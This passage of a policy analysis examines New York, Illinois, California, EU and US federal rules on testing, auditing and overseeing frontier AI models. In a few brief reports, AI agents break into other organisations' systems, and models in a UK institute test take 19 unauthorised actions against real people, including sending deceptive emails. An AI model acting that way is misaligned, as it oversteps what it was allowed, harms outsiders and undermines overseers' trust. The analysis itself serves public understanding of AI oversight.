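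The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to the governor's announcement in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office will bring the lawsuits over missing reports, false statements and breaches of frameworks, while DIGIT can impose the daily penalties itself.

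DFS guidance requires developers to file risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the first period is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April. A company could find a serious risk in early January and wait almost four months to include it in a summary, unless the risk led to a reportable incident.

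As in California, these summaries only have to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. WRFA and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describe them as quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, which makes the duty sound broader than it is.

DIGIT keeps the summaries confidential but can send them to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing such reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. California could then check whether a company had described the same risk differently in its filing there.

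### The Binghamton centre

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). More than 80 researchers from across the state are to take part in its work, which includes independently testing advanced AI systems. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Hochul said in SUNY's copy of the announcement.

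The state had announced the centre in January, with more emphasis on research into responsible AI. The centre has $30 million from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million in state capital funding, according to *Binghamton University Lands Record $55 Million Commitment* (Chowdhry, 2026). It can also use Empire AI's computers. Good tests could still strain its budget, because at the prices quoted earlier, a test set of 200 serious unpublished software flaws would cost between 18% and 36% of its funding.

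A bigger problem is that the RAISE Act doesn't give the centre access to companies' models, or give DIGIT or the attorney general a right to test them. The centre can presumably still test released models as an ordinary customer, within the companies' terms of use, and download models with public weights. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* was therefore slightly too pessimistic in concluding that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

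For a closed model, however, a customer sees only the version with its safeguards. The centre also can't examine an unreleased model that a company is already using internally. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, but New York's centre would need the company's consent.

Some companies agree to such access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had promised to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access", including some unreleased models for Apollo. Companies choose their own evaluators under this kind of arrangement, and OpenAI's did not include the Binghamton centre.

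The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. It doesn't need special access, because the frameworks are public apart from redactions. DIGIT might also be able to share the confidential risk summaries with the centre, since SUNY is a state institution and the Act lets the office send them to "other governmental entities". The centre would then know some of the developers' concerns and could take them into account when choosing its tests.

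### What DIGIT's rules could add

DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act. It can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as making developers send DIGIT their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. In their findings, legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". That language would help DIGIT defend a detailed reporting rule.

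For example, a rule could require every summary of a cyber test to include the number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, the tools the model had and the model version tested. DIGIT might even be able to require enough detail for others to repeat the tests. This would restore part of the June bill's record-keeping duty, but only for tests that developers chose to run.

A rule about frameworks could have a stronger effect, because developers must follow their frameworks. Suppose DIGIT decided that describing an assessment "in detail" includes stating the minimum number of attempts per task. Company B would have to put a number in its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if it made fewer attempts. But a rule limited to disclosure couldn't require 50 attempts, so Company B could set its minimum at one.

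A rule requiring particular tests, outside evaluators or access for the Binghamton centre would be much harder to defend. The Act requires developers to describe how they handle thresholds and third-party assessment, and it mentions additional requirements only for reporting and publication. DIGIT also can't raise the Act's penalties. If DIGIT tried to ban models that pose an unreasonable risk, a developer could point out that the legislature had just repealed that ban.

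Hochul is also considering a requirement for "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae. This would affect how companies build and run their models, so it would probably need a new law.

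## Illinois's audit law and duties to use outside evaluators

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires an AI developer to hire an outside auditor.

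Much of the Act copies California's law. It covers the same large frontier developers and catastrophic risks, and it requires developers' frameworks to address the same ten subjects. As in California, a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The penalties and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents match New York's. The Act adds a small requirement that large developers publish the summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies.

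### When each duty starts

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and audit duties start later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also gives that effective date and lists a later start for some duties. Capitol News Illinois incorrectly reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

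| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay the fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | 1 January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2028 |
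| Hire an auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first becoming a large frontier developer, if that is later |

A large developer that releases a model in 2027 must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This gap shouldn't matter much, because California already requires these companies to have one.

A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

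### What the auditor does

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with it, except where the developer's framework deals with incidents.

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor's report must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do the job. The report names the people who worked on the audit, describes their methods and the information they reviewed, and discloses any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

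Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest, and it has no waiting period for people who move between the two companies. It also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace one it found too strict.

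The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But it can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for a document that explains how to get around a model's biological safeguards, but they would make it very hard to check thousands of test logs.

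Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If either asks for more, the developer may still make the redactions that the Act permits, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

The Act includes no duty to give the state unredacted audit reports, which is a weakness. Suppose the auditor finds that a developer skipped a test it had promised, and the developer redacts the passage as a trade secret. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, but the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue without having read the passage. The drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, because the Act exempts those in the state's possession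 from public-records requests.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

A developer may eventually be able to comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires equivalent audits. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes an outside auditor, but it probably wouldn't qualify because it is voluntary.

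### Passing the audit with a weak test

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, though the auditor verifies compliance, not the safety of the model.

The auditor of Company B, the invented developer whose framework promised very little, finds that the published framework has a short paragraph on each of the ten subjects. Under the framework, staff choose a benchmark they consider suitable. The auditor confirms from the logs that they chose one and ran it, and from meeting minutes that senior managers discussed the model's 60% score before the release. The transparency report gives the score and truthfully states that no outside evaluator took part. The auditor concludes that Company B has substantially complied.

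Suppose an external evaluator tests the same model with ordinary hacking tools and 50 attempts per task. The model solves 90% of the benchmark, then breaks into a practice network through an unpublished flaw. The audit would not have uncovered this, because the Act gives the auditor a right of access to "materials", which most naturally means documents and records, and doesn't require anyone to run the model.

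A determined auditor could use the review of internal controls to point out that Company B's managers had no criterion for judging the score. But the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which come mainly from financial auditing and don't define a good hacking test.

The audit is much more useful against Company A, which promised 50 attempts per task and two external evaluators, then made only 20 attempts per task and hired one evaluator. An auditor who compared the framework with the logs would find both breaches. In California, the attorney general might never learn of them unless an employee came forward. Illinois's audit requirement therefore makes breaking a specific promise riskier, but it also gives companies another reason to make vague ones.

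### The audit that California dropped

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have partly addressed this problem. According to the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in July 2025, large developers would have needed an annual audit starting in 2030. The auditor would have had to report every instance in which the developer's safety protocol was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied, and Company B's protocol would have had many such instances.

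The draft would also have made the auditor send a summary directly to the attorney general, and an auditor who broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000. But it would not have required the auditor to test the model.

Senator Wiener changed the bill after talks with interested groups and the governor's administration. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he went through the amendments at a hearing on 11 September 2025 but didn't mention the audit or explain why it had been removed.

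The final law leaves the use of outside evaluators to developers, who only have to describe their approach and summarise the evaluators' involvement. The July draft would have required developers to state how long the evaluators had access before release, how extensive that access was, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or on what they could disclose. Under the final wording, a company could report that an outside firm had tested its model for cyber risk without saying whether the firm had three days with the public version or two months with the safeguards removed.

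### The EU Code's external evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires outsiders to test the model itself. The first draft called for independent experts, such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators, to test models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final version makes signatories responsible for finding qualified independent external evaluators to assess systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing.

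There are two exceptions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions for a reference model.
- The developer can't secure qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

To use the second exception, the developer must have started looking for evaluators early and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that plans to release a model on 1 June and first contacts an evaluator in mid-May would have a weak claim to this exception.

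Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, they should get adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with this access could have found the problem that Company B's auditor missed.

The Code is voluntary, and its second exception is easier to use when evaluators are scarce. Still, it is the only one of these regimes that requires an outsider to examine what the model can do. A company that operates in both places may need an auditor for Illinois and an evaluator for the EU, and neither can replace the other.

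### California's register of auditors

California will regulate AI auditors, although it doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois's first audits will probably take place before the register exists.

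An earlier definition of a covered audit, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, included only audits that a state statute required. The final law covers any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary audit of a company's compliance with SB 53 would count. A pure capability test probably wouldn't, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

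The independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor can't audit work that it designed or carried out for the client. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but under the final law an auditor could join the client within days of finishing the audit.

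The report must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. If a developer refused to release its test logs, the client's report would have to include that refusal. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This probably gives large accounting firms an advantage, although their experience with financial controls doesn't equip them to judge the quality of a biology test.

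An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Registration is not a state endorsement. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group, supported AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813.

The register could be expensive for a small profession. In August 2025, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the scheme. If 20 auditors covered the full cost through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. This example may be too pessimistic, because the law covers audits of many kinds of AI and having more auditors would lower the fee. But even a tenth of that fee would be a noticeable expense for a small non-profit.

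### Finding, paying and protecting outsiders

When the California governor's expert group asked for comments in March 2025, respondents raised doubts about whether there were enough qualified evaluators. They pointed to an immature market for third-party evaluation, a lack of standards and difficulty getting access to models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a legal duty would help create the market, and proposed delaying the duty until 2030 to give the market time to grow. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from the governor's signature.

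I think the committee was right that firms won't train auditors for audits nobody has to buy.

The market for these audits will stay small because so few companies build these models. Suppose ten large developers share five audit firms, with two clients each. Losing one client would cost a firm half its revenue from this work. Illinois's ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't remove the pressure to please a client, since the developer can hire another firm next year.

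California's experts distinguished contractors, whom they called second parties, from third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, an Illinois auditor is closer to a second party, and so is an evaluator whom a developer chooses and pays under the EU Code. The experts suggested that states could use federal AI institutions to run standardised evaluations, which would avoid the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Illinois could also extend the fee it already charges large developers and use the money to pay auditors chosen by the state, although this would need a new law.

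The time and access evaluators get are harder to judge from outside, because companies don't have to disclose them in detail. The Code's suggested testing period of 20 business days gives signatories a benchmark, but the state laws set no minimum. Restoring the disclosure rules from the July draft of SB 53 would be an easy improvement. It wouldn't guarantee evaluators more time, but a company that allowed only three days would have to disclose that.

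Researchers without a contract usually test released models as ordinary customers. A serious test for dangerous capabilities can look like misuse, so the company might close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaching its terms of use. Under the EU Code, signatories should give some independent evaluators free access after release and not retaliate against them for their findings, provided that the evaluators follow conditions such as leaving users' data alone. This protection may not cover researchers whom the company hasn't accepted as evaluators, and Illinois's Act has no equivalent.

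An evaluator's contract may stop it from warning anyone. The July draft of SB 53 would have prohibited developers from using contracts to prevent outside assessors from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. Illinois's whistleblower rules protect the developer's own employees who work on critical safety risks, but not the staff of an outside evaluator. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees only when they report misconduct by the auditor, so employees who report that a client's model is dangerous would need protection from another law.

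## US executive-branch policy on model testing, 2023 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois don't give any state agency the right to test a frontier model. Federal agencies do test these models, but they have mostly depended on the developers' consent. Much of federal policy on testing comes from executive orders, which are the president's instructions to federal agencies. An order can bind a company only under a power that Congress has granted, and a later president can quickly revoke it.

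### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report their red-team test results to the government. Only the reporting was binding. The order set no passing score and gave the government no power to stop a release because of a bad result.

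The government's own tests were voluntary for AI companies. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't cover other frontier developers.

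President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The testing agreements were separate from that duty. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", which fits what the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, although no federal rule had replaced the reporting duty.

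### Executive Order 14409

Advanced cyber capabilities brought model testing back into federal policy. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

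The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold that officials set through the classified test. The definition doesn't depend on training compute or the developer's revenue. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Testing for capability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. A small distilled model that was very good at hacking could qualify, however little compute its developer had used. But the test is secret, so a developer can't determine for itself whether its model qualifies. It has to ask the government, which the order allows while the model is still under development.

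The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the testing. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The agencies must consult NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, the part of NIST that already had experience testing models.

The order is partly meant to help defenders fix serious software flaws, such as those in software that hospitals use, before criminals can use a new model to find them. The developer and the government can choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to the model and use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies confirm such flaws and coordinate the patches.

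Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to the trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which could make a considerable difference. For example, a developer might plan to release a model to its partners on 31 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order's wording, the government could start testing on 1 October and finish a month before the public release. If the 30 days ran up to the public release, testing would start on 1 November and continue until the release, leaving no time to deal with a bad result.

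Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, which is close to the appropriate testing period under the EU Code. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the agency could warn the developer and help the grid's operator prepare, but the order wouldn't let it stop the release. The developer has no duty to submit the model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing.

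Breaking Defense (2026) argued that although most of the system was voluntary, "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the order requires the NSA to develop its tests whether or not companies take part. This is true in the limited sense that the NSA can test a released model without the developer's help and label it a covered frontier model. But the order attaches no duties to that label and gives the NSA no way to demand an unreleased model.

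Companies may still feel they have little choice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the review periods, trusted partners and clearinghouse could become "de facto compliance expectations". For example, a bank might prefer a model that the government had reviewed, or a developer might worry about its federal contracts. Developers may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review because the administration has been willing to use compulsion. The Congressional Research Service notes that, separately from the order, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

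### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the framework almost on time. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the framework and that the administration didn't plan to publish it.

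It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it appears to have remained so in early December. Descriptions of its contents therefore rely on leaks and anonymous sources, mostly as Nolan collected them:

- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing said that the framework clearly defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
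- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the final version as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees.

If these accounts are right, the framework's "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber test doesn't cover. The framework also apparently leaves out open-weight models, while the order makes no exception for them. This exclusion is strange for a safety test, because a company that discovers a danger in a closed model can restrict access or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most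 worry policymakers in Washington, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although Chinese companies would have had little reason to submit them voluntarily.

Reviewers who test a nearly finished model see the safeguards that customers will get, and their results are less likely to go out of date before the release. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and it will be reluctant to delay a scheduled launch. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing, so a review just before launch might have come too late. Limiting employees' access during the review would help only for those 30 days.

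Smaller and open-source developers object that if customers come to regard a government review as a seal of approval, developers outside the framework may lose business to the large companies that helped to shape it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the administration to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested information about the framework and sued to enforce its request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It filed the case in a federal court in Washington, over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

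It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. It is much less clear why the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the criteria for trusted partners need to be secret.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign.

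The Accord is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
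2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first commitment goes further than the state laws in one respect. California's law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the signatories promised a result, namely that their models would not hack systems in unintended ways. Given the events of summer 2026, some signatories may well have trouble keeping that promise.

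The commitments on testing are much weaker. A company has to monitor capabilities, but the Accord doesn't specify which tests to run or what to do if a model is dangerous. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, which might not involve testing what the model can do. Company B, the invented developer with the weak test, could probably meet this part of the Accord by hiring someone to confirm that its monitoring system was running.

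The Accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that falsely told customers it was complying might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, based on the false statement rather than the failure to comply. A company that admitted it had stopped complying would be much harder to sue. The signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

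Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a different legal risk, which is that complying with the Accord could violate antitrust law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and competitors can break that law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down AI development.

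The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met with the administration. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article lists SpaceX as a signatory, whereas the September reports listed xAI. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing. However, it is odd that the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check.

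The officials at this meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027. It is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. Its announced task is to coordinate federal policy, and developers were given no new duty to test their models in the announcement.

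### CAISI in November 2026

CAISI is the most obvious federal body to test models for dangerous capabilities, but it was struggling by the autumn of 2026. Its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At the prices quoted earlier, a single cyber test built on 200 serious unpublished flaws could use up its entire budget for a year or two.

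The centre also lacked a permanent director. One started in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting director in November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could now soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a large company. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both groups could be right, but a centre with more influence and less independence would be a worse check on the companies' own results.

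The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders can no longer judge its work. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, even OpenAI, whose models the centre was set up to test, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### The case for voluntary testing

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. The administration finalised its framework 62 days after Trump signed the order. By contrast, the Commission couldn't enforce the EU's duty to evaluate models until two years after the AI Act entered into force. The models that prompted the June order could have been obsolete by the time Congress passed a law about them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the benefit as an "early look" at powerful models.

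However, the comparison shows how quickly officials can write a voluntary framework, not how quickly they can run good tests under it. Nobody outside the process can check how many models the government has reviewed or what it found.

Cooperation can also produce better tests than a legal duty that companies resent. A developer that trusts the testers may show them how to get the best performance from its model, or switch off safeguards that would hide its capabilities. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards turned off, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan. This was an alarming failure of the institute's controls, but testing the public versions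 might not have revealed the behaviour. The institute also disclosed the incident, whereas CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

The argument from the NSA's classified expertise is plausible but has the least public evidence. The NSA knows how hostile governments attack networks, and it can use flaws and methods that no private evaluator has seen. Because its tests are classified, the answers shouldn't end up in a model's training data. NIST and most private evaluators would struggle to match this. These are reasons to expect the NSA's tests to be good, but outsiders can't know whether they are without published results.

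### The case against

The Congressional Research Service lists developers' freedom to refuse outside testing among the likely gaps in the order, along with narrow criteria for covered models and reviews too short to find the risks. Developers were slow to give Britain's institute the access they had promised at Bletchley, which supports the concern about refusal. A company is also most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result or faces a competitor's launch, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

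Executive policy is also easy to reverse. Trump or a successor could withdraw Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, and CAISI's reports stopped without any change in the law. Companies deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on secure testing facilities have reason to wonder how long the policy will last.

The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a test gave a model too few attempts or poor tools, the NSA could wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. A private researcher could find the same error in a published evaluation within days. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so a utility that the government turned down couldn't tell whether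 it was unsuitable or just lacked connections.

Some opponents of regulation dislike the policy for almost the opposite reason. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The order's text clearly rules out licensing, so whether the accusation is accurate depends on how officials use the framework. But secrecy makes it hard to disprove, because a company under informal pressure can't point to a published rule that protects it.

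The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the system voluntary. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, would act as outside assessors in the classified process, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose tests they would check, than of the developers. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests. Neither change would help if a developer refused to submit its model.

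## Powers a government can use to compel testing

No federal AI statute lets the US government compel a developer to submit a model for testing. Several older laws on wartime production, exports and consumer protection let officials demand documents, but it is much harder to find one that lets them demand a test.

### The survey power behind the 2023 reporting duty

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed relied on the part of the Act that covers gathering information. The Commerce Department explained in Federal Register (2024) that the government can require reports and records, inspect a company's premises and property, and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence.

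On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing the largest models or planning to. That September it proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large computing cluster, planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

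The questions would have covered the security of model weights and the results of red-team tests. The Commerce Department wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help terrorists obtain biological weapons.

Commerce could easily have received the results too late to influence a release. Suppose a company planned to start training in July, test the model in October and release it on 1 November. It would have notified Commerce by 15 April, before it had a model to test. Further notifications would have been due on 15 July, after training began, and on 15 October. If Commerce had sent its questions on 20 October, the company could have waited until 19 November to answer, 18 days after the release.

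The proposed rule also didn't require anyone to run a test. Company B, the hypothetical developer that ran one benchmark without giving its model any tools, could have complied by reporting that one score.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But the survey power comes from the Act, so a president could use it for AI again. A company might argue in court that the power is for studying industrial capacity, not the dangers of a chatbot. Commerce argued that the armed forces will depend on these models and need to know whether they are reliable and secure. This argument is fairly persuasive for tests of hacking or weapons capabilities, but less so for tests of whether a model manipulates consumers.

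A more immediate problem is that the Defense Production Act keeps expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as part of a funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Without another extension, the government would lose the survey power, which isn't among the few sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as not expiring.

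### Ordering a company to run or submit to a test

The government could try to use the survey power to require tests as well as reports, by arguing that a model is a company's property and that testing it is a form of inspection. The wording arguably allows this reading. However, an inspection must serve the administration of the Act, and a judge might doubt that Congress had AI evaluations in mind when it wrote about premises and property.

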